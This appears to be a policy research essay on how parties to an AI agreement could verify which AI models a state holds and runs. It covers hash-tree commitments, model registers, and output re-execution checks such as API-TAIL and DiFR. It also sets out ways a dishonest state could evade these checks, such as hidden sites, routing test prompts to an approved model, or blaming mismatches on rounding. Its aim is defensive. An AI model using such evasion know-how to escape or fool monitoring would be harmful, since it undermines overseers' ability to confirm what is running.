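# Verifying which AI models a state or company holds and runs, as an alternative to verifying its training runs

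## Why checking training runs can miss a model, and what an inventory would add

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep to its rules. Under the START treaties, for example, Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles. Governments that agreed to limit advanced AI would want similar assurance about each other, and most proposals focus on computing power, tracking who owns the specialised chips and how much training those chips do. Alternatively, a party could submit a list of the trained models it holds (a model inventory), and inspectors could then check which models its chips are running (deployment monitoring).

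An inventory is appealing because a large AI model is physically a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets those numbers. Chips run the model on example data, measure how far off its outputs are, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this thousands or millions of times. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for months. In inference, somebody loads the finished weights onto chips, enters a prompt and gets an output, without changing the weights. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did, and the connections between those chips can be much slower.

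Suppose a firm in State A trains Model M, which has 1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 1 terabyte (TB). Under an AI agreement, State B has declared eight models, not including M, and three data centres. The data centres hold a total of 50,000 AI chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so B's stock is substantial but only about 0.25% of the total. B then secretly obtains M.

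Copying M is trivial, even though making it was an industrial project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of checking methods, puts the price of a 2 TB drive at $90, and M would fill half of one. The firm in State A still has its own copy, so it may not notice anything wrong.

### What training-run verification looks for

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early, detailed scheme for training-run verification, which means checking how much computing a party uses to train models, and how. The scheme has three parts. Software built into each AI chip pauses the chip at random moments and records a fingerprint of whatever piece of a model's weights is in memory. The chip's owner keeps a transcript of every training run (data, settings, intermediate versions of the weights) and has to show inspectors that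 this transcript would have produced the fingerprinted weights. Governments also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can train on chips unknown to inspectors. Inspectors need to examine only a random sample, because a large run spreads over many chips and finding evidence on one chip is enough to reveal it. Suppose B's 50,000 chips are as fast as Nvidia's H100 and each records a fingerprint every ten days on average. Under Shavit's formula, inspectors would need to make about 385 chip inspections a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run that reaches twice a limit of roughly 10^25 operations.

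That is a modest burden for a strong result, but it would not reveal M. The firm in State A did all of M's training on State A's chips, and B's transcripts accurately describe B's own models. Even if inspectors examined all 50,000 chips instead of 385 a year, they would find no sign of the run that produced M, because it did not take place in B. They would also miss a model that B bought from a corrupt employee or received as a gift from an ally. Shavit acknowledges that finished weights can be "copied undetectably" and leaves the spread of dangerous trained models outside the paper's scope.

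A footnote in the same paper points towards a remedy. A chip running a model holds its weights in memory, just as a chip training one does, so the same snapshots could in principle detect inference. But Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell AI training from other work on the same hardware, such as climate modelling. The scheme as written would therefore exempt some fraction of chips from logging, and B could run M on those chips.

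### Why interest has grown

Only specialists worried about this until 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. The signers fear that AI systems will soon do most of the work of building their successors, faster than anyone can understand or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, though they do not call for a slowdown now. As Nolan explained, a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the labs want a neutral party to be able to confirm that everyone has slowed.

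The statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, does not name a mechanism or mention chips, training runs or inventories, so it doesn't support checking models rather than training. Its subject is still relevant to that choice. When AI systems do AI research, much of that work is inference, with a company running its best model internally on its own chips. Anyone who wanted to pace that research would need to know what a company is running as well as what it is training.

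On 12 September, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) noted that the industry's proposals depend on collaboration and, to some extent, on government regulation. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) considered how the US and China might turn broad goals into claims that an outsider can check, and described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity.

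The hardware firm Amodo's reply to the July statement, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, gives examples of claims to verify. One is that a given set of chips is running a specific model that has passed certain tests. The firm also asked companies and governments to say which claims matter most, since some tools can check only one kind.

### Holding, running, and running only one

A party can make three similar-sounding claims about its models: "these are all the models we hold", "these are all the models we run", and "these chips run only this model". Some of these claims are much harder to check than others.

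"These chips run only this model" is the easiest claim to verify, because inspectors know where the chips are and can put equipment around them. If B sets aside 1,000 chips in one data centre and says that they run only its third declared model, inspectors have to establish that the model is the one B named and that the chips do no other work. Ruling out other work accounts for much of the difficulty. Baker and colleagues point out that if a rule merely requires a company to run the model it claims to run, inspectors need only confirm that the claimed work took place. Neither version requires a search of the rest of the country, but because the claim covers so little hardware, it shows little on its own. B could prove it honestly about those 1,000 chips while running M on the other 49,000.

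The claim "These are all the models we run" covers every chip B controls. One way to establish it is to prove the narrower claim for all 50,000 declared chips, with the list of eight models in place of a single one, and then show that B has no other chips. The second step makes this claim much harder to establish, because it means searching for chips that may not exist. AI chips are, however, better suited to counting than the other resources that go into AI. Baker and colleagues compared these resources and judged chips to be relatively specialised and bulky. Electricity has many other uses, and data and algorithms take up hardly any space.

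Their method also covers only "large-scale" computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and M would run on a handful. Inspectors could therefore use it to confirm something closer to "these are all the models we run at scale". Only two of the six kinds of checking in the survey might cover small deployments of a leading model: security features inside the chips, and devices that copy network traffic.

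If inspectors only queried B's public AI services to identify its models, without checking its chips, they would miss any model B runs privately, such as one used for hacking or internal research. A dishonest operator might also recognise the test queries and route them to an approved model.

"These are all the models we hold" is the hardest of the three claims to verify, and no technical method comes close to establishing it. A weight file in storage occupies no AI chip, so inspectors looking for M would have to examine every drive in State B, including the ones B does not show them. That leaves human sources, such as an engineer who reports the theft, an official who contradicts a colleague in an interview, or a spy. The framework that Baker and colleagues propose does not cover this claim, since it accounts for the use of computing and a stored file uses none.

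How much that matters depends on what the agreement is for. Weights do nothing until somebody loads them onto chips, so an agreement about what AI systems do in the world can tolerate some uncertainty about stored weights. The uncertainty matters more if the agreement is meant to stop one side from pulling ahead, because B could start running M the day it withdrew, while a state without M would face months of training. The agreement should probably require the full list anyway, but expect proof only of the part about which models are running. Even a false list is useful to the other side, because if an informant later reveals M, B will have lied in a formal declaration and cannot call the omission a misunderstanding.

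### Four things to establish

The survey uses two terms from computer security, "prover" for the party whose declaration is being examined (here State B) and "verifier" for whoever examines it. The framework starts from a distinction used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A declaration is correct if it contains nothing false and complete if it leaves nothing out. An inventory can easily be correct but incomplete. B's list of eight models, for example, may be accurate in every line and still lack M.

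Baker and colleagues found this division too coarse for AI and ended up with four subgoals. In State B they would work as follows.

- Declared uses are accurate (subgoal 1.A). B's records say that a block of chips spent March running its third model. If those chips were really running M under the third model's name, the records are false.
- Declared uses comply with the rules (1.B). Honest records can describe a forbidden act. B might openly run a model that never received a required approval, and hope that the verifier overlooks it.
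- Declared data centres do nothing else (2.A). Each entry in B's records may be true while some of the 50,000 chips spend part of their time on M, with no entry to show for it.
- No data centres are hidden (2.B). B's three declared sites may be spotless because M runs at a fourth.

Correctness corresponds to 1.A, and completeness to 2.A and 2.B together. 1.B adds compliance, which depends on what the agreement forbids. That is a separate question from whether B is telling the truth. Technical researchers have adopted this numbering. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses 1.A and 2.A and explicitly excludes 1.B.

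The authors built the framework so that compliance follows by logic: if all four statements are true, B cannot have used large-scale computing in breach of the rules. In practice the verifier has only some probability of noticing a breach of each, and those probabilities do not average out. Suppose, with invented figures, that inspectors would catch false records 95 per cent of the time, a rule-breaking model 90 per cent, unrecorded work 90 per cent and a hidden site 20 per cent. The average is about 74 per cent. But B needs only one way to run M, and if it wants to avoid detection it will take the hidden site. The chance of catching it is then about 20 per cent:

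P(detection) ≈ min(P(1.A), P(1.B), P(2.A), P(2.B))

Spending money to raise the 95 to 99 adds no security while the 20 stays the same, so a verification proposal with one excellent component can still be weak.

The rule is an approximation, for two reasons that Baker and colleagues give. First, if the least-watched route is ruinously expensive, B may prefer a riskier but cheaper one. This is somewhat reassuring when the violation is a training run that needs thousands of hidden chips, but offers very little reassurance when the violation is running M. Second, B could split the violation between unrecorded work in its declared data centres and a small hidden site, keeping each part too small to count as large-scale. They suggest allowing a margin for this, for example by setting the threshold for each check at half the threshold for the agreement as a whole.

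The weakest part is probably the search for hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed agreements and found that they cover the control of monitored chips more fully than the search for unmonitored ones. They also concluded that as a violation comes to need less computing, controlling monitored chips and tracking new ones remain fairly effective, but detecting hidden capacity becomes unworkable first, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to rule out. They had in mind a gradual decline as training methods improve. Theft of a finished model creates the same problem at once, because the state that steals it only needs enough computing to run the model, not to train it.

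## Deciding what must be declared

State B has declared eight models, but its data centres probably hold hundreds of files derived from them: compressed copies, versions tuned for coding, snapshots saved halfway through training. B could leave all of these off its list and sincerely believe the list was complete. Inspectors can call an unlisted model an omission only if the agreement defines "model" and states which models a party must list.

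### What counts as one model

Under the simplest definition, every distinct file is a separate model. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256), and changing even one of M's trillion parameters produces a completely different string. The hash therefore also changes when engineers fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrower set of examples), compress it (store each number in fewer bits), merge it with another (blend the two sets of weights), or just save the same numbers in a different order. Comparing hashes shows whether two files are identical, but not whether they are nearly identical.

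Hashes are almost useless in an agreement that bans particular files, because a slightly altered copy of a banned model has a hash that is not on the list. They work much better in an agreement that permits only particular files. Any altered copy is then automatically unlisted, and inspectors can object to a model they did not previously know existed. However, honest parties have to file a new entry for every small repair.

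Alternatively, the agreement could define models by descent, so that a fine-tuned or compressed M still counts as M. The firm in State A would presumably see it that way. But descent has no clear cutoff. If B trains its copy for another six months, at some point most of the work in it is B's own. A merged model descends from two models, possibly from different countries. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate an older one's answers, without copying any weights. New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced models, originally covered models distilled from them, according to a summary on JD Supra, but the final text uses only the amount of computing used in training. Unless B volunteers a model's ancestry, inspectors would also need a lineage test, a way of telling whether one model derives from another.

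Defining models by behaviour would catch distilled copies, and it comes closest to what governments care about, which is what a model can do. But separately trained models often score alike, so a model that a state or company trained itself could be mistaken for M. One file can also behave like several different models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 reliably do better on many tasks when they have longer to think. A model might also pass every test but behave differently on inputs the testers never tried.

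McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, met the same problem when they designed a national register. They describe OpenAI's GPT-3 as a group of eight models at publication and count at least fifty by 2024. Their solution comes from drug regulation, where a firm can register several strengths of one medicine together. A developer would register a family of models, then submit full details only for a new member that exceeds the family's previous best by, say, 20 per cent in size, training compute, training data or a dangerous capability, and just the names of other members. To discourage developers from putting all their models into one family, every member would have to meet the requirements that apply to the most capable one.

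This suits a regulator who mostly trusts the companies, but B could easily abuse it. If B's largest declared model had 900 billion parameters, M would be only 11 per cent bigger, and with plausible training figures B could add it to the family by name alone. An inventory meant for rivals therefore needs a hash for every file, even if it groups files into families to save paperwork. Each entry can then name the model's parent, and behaviour is best left to the tests a model has to pass.

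### How a party commits to its files

B won't hand its weights to State A, and A has no reason to trust a list of names. B can instead give A a commitment, which is a fingerprint of each file. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the file's content, but it prevents B from later passing off a different file as the one it declared. With eight files, it works as follows.

1. B computes a hash of each weight file, h1 to h8. An ordinary server can hash a terabyte in under an hour.
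2. B joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four new hashes. It does the same again to get two, and once more to get one. That last hash is the root, and the whole structure is a hash tree, or Merkle tree.
3. B lodges the 32-byte root with the verifier, along with the date and the number of files.
4. Months later, inspectors ask about the third model. B produces the file inside an auditing environment, an isolated set of computers that keeps the weights secret. It also supplies three hashes from the tree: h4, the one covering files 1 and 2 (h12), and the one covering files 5 to 8 (h5678).
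5. The inspectors' equipment hashes the file to get h3 and works its way up:

h34 = H(h3, h4)
h1234 = H(h12, h34)
root = H(h1234, h5678)

If the result equals the root that B lodged, the third file was in the tree all along.

B could just as well lodge eight separate hashes for eight files, but the tree becomes useful when there are thousands. If each of B's models has 500 saved checkpoints, B has about 4,000 files to commit to. The number of extra hashes in a proof grows with the logarithm of the number of files, so 12 extra hashes (384 bytes) are enough to prove that a file is one of 4,096 in the tree.

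B would also want to mix a secret random number into each hash. Every proof exposes a few neighbouring hashes. Without the random numbers, A could hash all the openly published models and look for matches, learning which of them B uses. The random numbers also prevent A from searching for M this way, but that matters little because B is unlikely to list the exact file it stole.

A matching root proves that the file existed when the root was lodged and has not changed since, so B cannot swap in a less dangerous model once inspectors have chosen what to examine. It does not prove that B has described the file truthfully, that any chip is running it, or that B has no other models, since a tree of eight files is valid even if B holds a ninth.

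B could also hide M's hash among those of the 4,000 checkpoints without describing it. If somebody later exposed the theft, B could open that part of the tree and insist that it had declared M from the start. To prevent this, the agreement should require a readable entry for every hash in the tree and treat any hash without one as undeclared.

### Running only approved models

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) sketches a strict set of rules built on commitments like these, as an example of what the US, China and others might agree on. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and was published partly to attract corrections. Under its rules, developers would report each AI system during and after training. They would also give at least one independent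 body commitments to all the system's checkpoints and to the training data used between them. A system would have to be on an approved list before anyone ran it, even if it ran only inside the company that built it. It might get on the list by passing a standard set of tests, which the parties could revise as testing improves.

The other examples include a list of forbidden uses, such as covert influence campaigns, and a requirement that models reason in a form that humans can follow. Cankaya expects totals, such as the amount of computing used in training, to reveal too little to check such rules. The draft therefore calls for evidence about each piece of work on the chips. The verifier would receive only hashes of that evidence. The operator would keep the content and its own untrusted account of what each hash covers.

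An operator who can't produce content matching a hash fails the check outright, so a party has to store whatever it commits to. This is affordable for weights. If a model of M's size had 500 checkpoints at 1 TB each, they would fill 250 of the $90 drives that Baker and colleagues priced, for a total of $22,500. (Checkpoints that preserve the full state of training, so that engineers can resume it, are several times larger.)

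The approved list is the most useful of these rules against a thief. Inspectors only have to notice that a chip is running something unlisted, so the rule can work even if State A's firm hasn't discovered the theft.

It has two weaknesses. First, B could submit M for approval as a ninth home-grown model, and if M passed the tests, the list would protect the stolen model instead of exposing it. Some proposals therefore add a training-history requirement, under which a party must show how it made each model. Second, neither State A nor State B will give its rival a veto over its best models, so approval would probably have to be close to automatic. Any system that has a commitment on file and passes the agreed tests would go on the list. Even then, delays would be harmful, because a company that finds a security flaw wants to release the repaired model the same day, and the repaired model has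 a new hash and so would need a new approval. McKernon and colleagues left licensing out of their register partly because it would slow releases and provoke the laboratories, at a time when nobody understood the right standards well.

### Which files the rule covers

A checkpoint saved in the last week of training is nearly the finished model. If the inventory left checkpoints out, B could keep a working copy of a forbidden model and call it unfinished. Cankaya's rule removes this loophole and adds little work, because software can submit the hashes automatically during training.

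The software around a model, which developers call scaffolding, is harder to specify. It includes standing instructions, memory, web access and programs that coordinate several copies of a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the abilities and risks of AI systems increasingly come from scaffolding and from the computing power used to run them. Cankaya proposes that developers commit to scaffolding as well as weights. But engineers change this code many times a day, and ordinary work would stop if every change needed approval. An agreement could require a hash of every version but new approval only after a major change, such as giving a model control of new tools.

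The most consequential choice may be whether to include models that a company uses only internally. McKernon and colleagues would require registration only before a model's public release. They argue that earlier information is less reliable and that many versions are never released. They accept that a model can do harm before release, for instance if testers lose control of it or somebody steals the weights. Their compromise is defensible for a national register, but it would exempt M, since B would never offer a stolen model to the public.

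A military exemption would be just as damaging. B's armed forces might be the most eager users of M, and any exempt data centre would be the obvious place to run it. But no government will describe its military models to a rival. As a compromise, B could use commitments, lodging the hash and size of each military model but leaving the description blank. State A would still learn how many such models B has and roughly how big they are, which B's generals may not accept.

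Anyone can download openly published weights, so a full list of the copies in B would have to include those on researchers' laptops. It would be simpler for the parties to keep a shared catalogue of published models, with their hashes, and let either side hold those models without declaring them. B would then declare only its own modified versions. If the firm in State A published M, there would be no reason to check whether B secretly held a copy.

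All of this needs a threshold, or B would have to declare every spam filter. Most American rules use 10^26 training operations. McKernon and colleagues proposed four alternative triggers, which they set in 2024 to exclude models released before that year:

- 10^26 training operations
- 10^14 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data
- 10^12 parameters active while the model runs
- 10^23 training operations, if the model concerns a high-risk field such as biological weapons or hacking

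M would meet the third trigger only if it used all its parameters for each word, and many large models use only a fraction of them.

Training compute thresholds are especially hard to apply to an inventory of holdings, because a weight file does not record how much computing went into it. Even the developer may struggle to give a figure. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that engineers restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They also note that o1-mini outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics even though it almost certainly fell below 10^26. File size is far easier for an outsider to measure, but compression reduces it. M would take up only 500 gigabytes if stored at half a byte per parameter. The least bad option is probably a fairly low size limit, with a separate capability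 test for small models that perform unusually well.

How often a party must update the list depends on how quickly its holdings can change. McKernon and colleagues chose twice a year and rejected quarterly updates, which the US Commerce Department had proposed in 2024, as constant pressure on companies for little extra information. But B can copy M in an afternoon, so with a twice-yearly list it could hold M for almost six months before its declaration became false. Since a root is only 32 bytes, B's computers could submit a new one every day and leave the written descriptions for the twice-yearly update. Timing matters even more under an approved list, because a model's hash has to be on file before the model runs.

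### What existing registers ask for

New York City set up an early register in 2019 for algorithmic tools used by its own agencies, according to McKernon and colleagues. Later proposals focused on the most powerful models. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that developers confidentially disclose the size, training methods, training data and known abilities of any model slightly above GPT-4's level. Developers would keep the weights. Governments would make it illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, and customers could ask for proof of registration. The design by McKernon and colleagues, which Hadfield co-wrote, kept this reliance on customers and added fines set as a percentage of turnover.

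Having customers check models costs little, and customers have a reason to be careful if the law makes them liable. But they can only check models that are sold. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledged that most of those who comply would mean no harm, and saw the register partly as a way to separate them from people who merit a closer look.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came close to requiring companies to declare which models they held. It required companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" powerful models to report on the ownership and possession of the weights, and on how they protected them (Federal Register, 2023). A company that merely bought or stole a finished model had no such duty, so the requirement was narrower than it is sometimes described. The next clause applied to anyone who acquired or possessed large computing clusters, rather than models.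 President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Order 14409 of 2026 creates a category of "covered frontier models" but relies on voluntary oversight (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

China has the oldest national system. Convergence Analysis' *AI Model Registries* (2024) traces it to 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, which the government later extended to generative AI. In the US, states have passed their own laws in the absence of a federal one. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces its text. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as largely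 modelled on the other two.

| Law | What developers file | When | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing rules | Provider's name, field of use and a self-assessment, for algorithms that could sway or mobilise the public | Within 10 days of release | Government, starting from the provider's own assessment |
| EU AI Act | Notice that a general-purpose model has passed 10^25 training operations | Within two weeks | European Commission |
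| California SB 53 | Public report on each new or substantially modified frontier model released; confidential summaries of risks from internal use | At release; every three months | State officials |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar reports and summaries, plus a registration of the company | From 1 January 2027; registration renewed every two years | A new state office and the attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a company disclosure statement | From 1 January 2027 | State officials, and an independent auditor every year from 2028 |

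New York will register companies rather than their models, although its system sounds the most like an inventory. The registration portal opened on 10 November, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A company must give its names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. Illinois will also require a disclosure statement from each large developer, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

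None of these state laws would cover M because of how they define their terms. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to, and "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Its definition of "person" excludes government bodies. A government laboratory that stole M and used it in private would fall outside all three definitions. California's law defines developers and deployment in the same way.

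The victim might not have to report the theft either. In both states, theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, or if the thief goes on to cause another harm the law lists. The laws come closest to regulating possession in their definition of catastrophic risk, which includes risk from a developer's "storage" of a model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* uses the same wording.

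Outside checking is also limited. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires independent audits, and those auditors will examine whether a company complies with the law, not search its servers for other models. In California, companies explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. But from 2027, a California state department must review the law's definitions every year and consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

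### The case for regulating companies instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that lawmakers regulate any company whose annual spending on AI research, or on computing, passes a set level, instead of trying to define which models are dangerous. Regulators would then look at how the company behaves as a whole, including things that a description of a model would leave out, such as how the company guards its secret algorithms and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. American law treats banks and insurers this way because their products change faster than rules about those products could.

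Their case rests mainly on how quickly training thresholds went out of date. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have applied to models above 10^26 training operations. OpenAI had just introduced o1, which drew much of its strength from extra thinking time rather than extra training. Companies also have a reason to stay just below a threshold, and regulators then have to investigate training practices to catch them. California and New York ended up with a mixture, placing their heaviest duties on companies that have both trained a model above 10^26 operations and earned more than $500 million in a year.

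The argument is persuasive for domestic law, but it leaves more unresolved for an agreement between states. A spending trigger covers companies that build models at great expense, and it would miss a small new laboratory in State B that ran M on a few dozen chips and spent almost nothing on research. The agreement can avoid that gap by making State B itself the regulated entity, so that its companies, ministries and armed forces all share one duty to declare. Inspectors would still need hashes of particular files to compare with what they find on the chips. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves allow some requirements about models within a law that applies to companies.

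### A sample entry

Here is what State B might file for its third model. The figures are invented.

| Field | Entry | What the verifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Model 3 of 8 | Plain text |
| Holder | State B's national AI laboratory | Plain text |
| Size | 100 billion parameters at one byte each; 100 gigabytes | Plain text |
| Weights | Final file | Hash |
| Parent model | None; trained from scratch | Plain text |
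| Training | 10 trillion tokens; 6 × 10^24 operations; 43 days on 4,000 chips | Plain text; full record kept by B under a hash |
| Checkpoints | 500 files | Hashes in a tree; B lodges the root |
| Derived versions | One compressed, one fine-tuned for coding | A separate hash and short entry for each |
| Scaffolding | 14 versions so far | Hashes; plain-text list of the tools the model can use |
| Use | Public service and internal research; 1,000 chips at Site 1 run only this model | Plain text |
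| Approval | Passed the agreed tests on 1 May 2026 | Plain text; test record kept by B under a hash |
| Last update | Root lodged daily; description revised on 1 November 2026 | Plain text |

Before visiting any site, inspectors can check whether the numbers in an entry are consistent. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Model 3, with 10^11 parameters and 10^13 training tokens, would therefore take about 6 × 10^24 operations, which matches the declared figure. An H100-type chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, so 4,000 of them would need about 43 days.

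If B tried to pass M off as a ninth model of its own, it would have to fill in the same lines. M has a trillion parameters, so training it on the same amount of data would take 6 × 10^25 operations, or about 434 days on those 4,000 chips. B would need to explain when its chips had done that training.

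## Checking that the model running is the one declared

State B has submitted a hash of Model 3 and says that 1,000 chips at Site 1 run only that model, but the hash does not show which model the chips are running. If inspectors have an output from Site 1, they need to know whether Model 3 produced it or whether B had loaded a different model, M, and still called it Model 3.

A verifier could test the service from outside, rerun the model, get a signed certificate from the chip, or require a mathematical proof. A check can cost a few cents or take many times the computing that produced the answer. All these methods test only the outputs the verifier sees, so they can't check a model whose outputs the state or company keeps to itself.

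### Testing a public service from outside

Customers of AI services already face a small version of this problem. Many firms sell access to the same openly published model, and a dishonest firm can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper one. The customer sees only text, so the obvious test is to send prompts and compare the answers statistically with those from a reference copy of the published model.

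It is hard to check that a firm is running the model it declared, because honest firms run the same model in different ways. They may choose different temperatures (which control how random the model's word choices are), penalise repetition, or add hidden instructions. An auditor has to allow for these differences to avoid accusing honest firms, but may then catch no dishonest ones. TokenRhythm Technologies, the company that developed the test *API-TAIL* (2026), compared it with two older tests. When the company made the same allowance for honest differences in the older tests and gave each 200 requests, neither ever caught a firm that swapped the model on 10 per cent of requests.

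API-TAIL relies on the fact that a language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The auditor runs the claimed model over each returned answer and measures how improbable its tokens were:

z = (surprise of the answer − surprise the model expects) / standard deviation

The auditor then finds the temperature at which these scores center on zero across all the answers. Legitimate differences in how the model is run mostly shift all the scores together, so this step corrects for them. Individual answers from another model tend to score high even after this adjustment. The auditor counts the answers with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than legitimate settings would produce.

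The test's developers tried it on 26 honest services offering two open models, and on six substitutes. No honest service set off a false alarm in more than 6.9 per cent of simulated audits. With 200 requests, the test caught a 10 per cent swap at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. An audit cost less than 16 US cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. The test did worst when the substitute was the claimed model's previous release, served from its developer's own platform with default settings. In that case it never caught a 10 per cent swap.

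M and Model 3 presumably differ more than successive releases do, so the statistics might work well enough. But the auditor needs the claimed model's weights, which B keeps secret, and outsiders cannot query a model that B runs privately. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also warns that resellers may recognise the test prompts, and a provider may do the same. Outside tests are a cheap way to discourage commercial services from misreporting which model they run, but they do little against a government that is hiding what it runs.

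### Running the model again

Inspectors who can see B's records can make a much stronger check by repeating the work. For Model 3, they would do this as follows.

1. For each request, B's servers record the prompt, the output, the settings and a random seed.
2. Later, inspectors choose some of the records. (How many they need is a question for the wider check on the data centre.)
3. Equipment in the auditing environment loads B's weight file and confirms that its hash is h3, the one B lodged.
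4. The equipment runs the model on the recorded prompt and compares the result with the recorded output.

Inspectors need the seed to check whether Model 3 produced a particular answer. At each step a model produces a score for every token it knows, and software then picks one partly at random. The randomness comes from a formula that starts from the seed, so anybody who has the seed can repeat the same picks, which leaves almost exactly one right answer. Without the seed, a huge number of answers would be plausible, and inspectors could say only that an answer was typical of Model 3. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues use the same property to detect stolen weights being smuggled out inside a model's answers. B must not be free to choose the seed afterwards, or it could try seeds until it found one that suited the text it wanted to file.

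Checking a model's output takes less computing time than generating it, because the model has to write its tokens one by one, while the checker already has the whole text and can process it in a single pass. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the checker can often process three to five times as many tokens per second.

If the comparison fails, inspectors learn that Model 3, as declared, did not produce the answer, but not which model did. Under an approved list, a failed comparison is enough to start an inquiry.

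### Why two honest runs can differ

If inspectors demanded identical text, an honest operator would often fail. Chips store numbers to a limited number of digits and round as they add, so the order of addition affects the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 each time, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010, because 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

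A GPU splits long sums into pieces, and the split depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is handling together. Batch size changes from moment to moment with demand. Different splits can give slightly different results, and occasionally this changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Everything after that token may then change too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran the same prompt through one large model 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers.

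A state or company running an undeclared model can blame any mismatch in outputs on rounding. To counter this, inspectors can measure how much mismatch rounding normally causes, or record enough detail to reproduce the rounding.

### Measuring normal disagreement

DiFR takes the statistical approach. For each token i, the checker adds the model's score to a random number g that the seed determines, scaled by the temperature T:

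total(i) = score(i) + T × g(i)

The token with the highest total is the one the model should have picked. The checker then works out how far the recorded token fell short:

gap = total(checker's token) − total(recorded token)

The gap is zero if the two tokens are the same. If the checker's top token has a total of 8.31, rounding plausibly explains a recorded token with a total of 8.29, but not one with a total of 5. The checker always continues from the recorded text, so one mismatched token does not invalidate the comparison of later ones. It then averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs known to have used the declared model.

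Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, collecting about a million tokens in each of nine configurations. The honest configurations used different GPUs and different ways of dividing the work. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The team then tried to detect various kinds of cheating:

- A copy of the model compressed to 4 bits per parameter stood out almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words. The AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was above 0.999.
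- A subtler economy, storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.
- Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was hard to detect in the 30-billion-parameter model when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPUs. It became detectable within a few thousand tokens once the checker used the same setup as the operator.

These are all small departures from the declared model, and the main experiments did not test swapping in an entirely different one. M should be much easier to catch than a compressed Model 3, because it would choose different tokens far more often. A page of text would probably be enough to detect it.

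The same team built a more sensitive check, in which the operator also stores a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values as it works. This check could detect 4-bit compression from two tokens. However, the fingerprint shows only that Model 3 processed the text, not that Model 3 wrote it. B could have M write an answer, pass the answer through Model 3 once, and file a valid fingerprint. Inspectors worried about M would therefore still need the seed check, and could use the fingerprint in addition.

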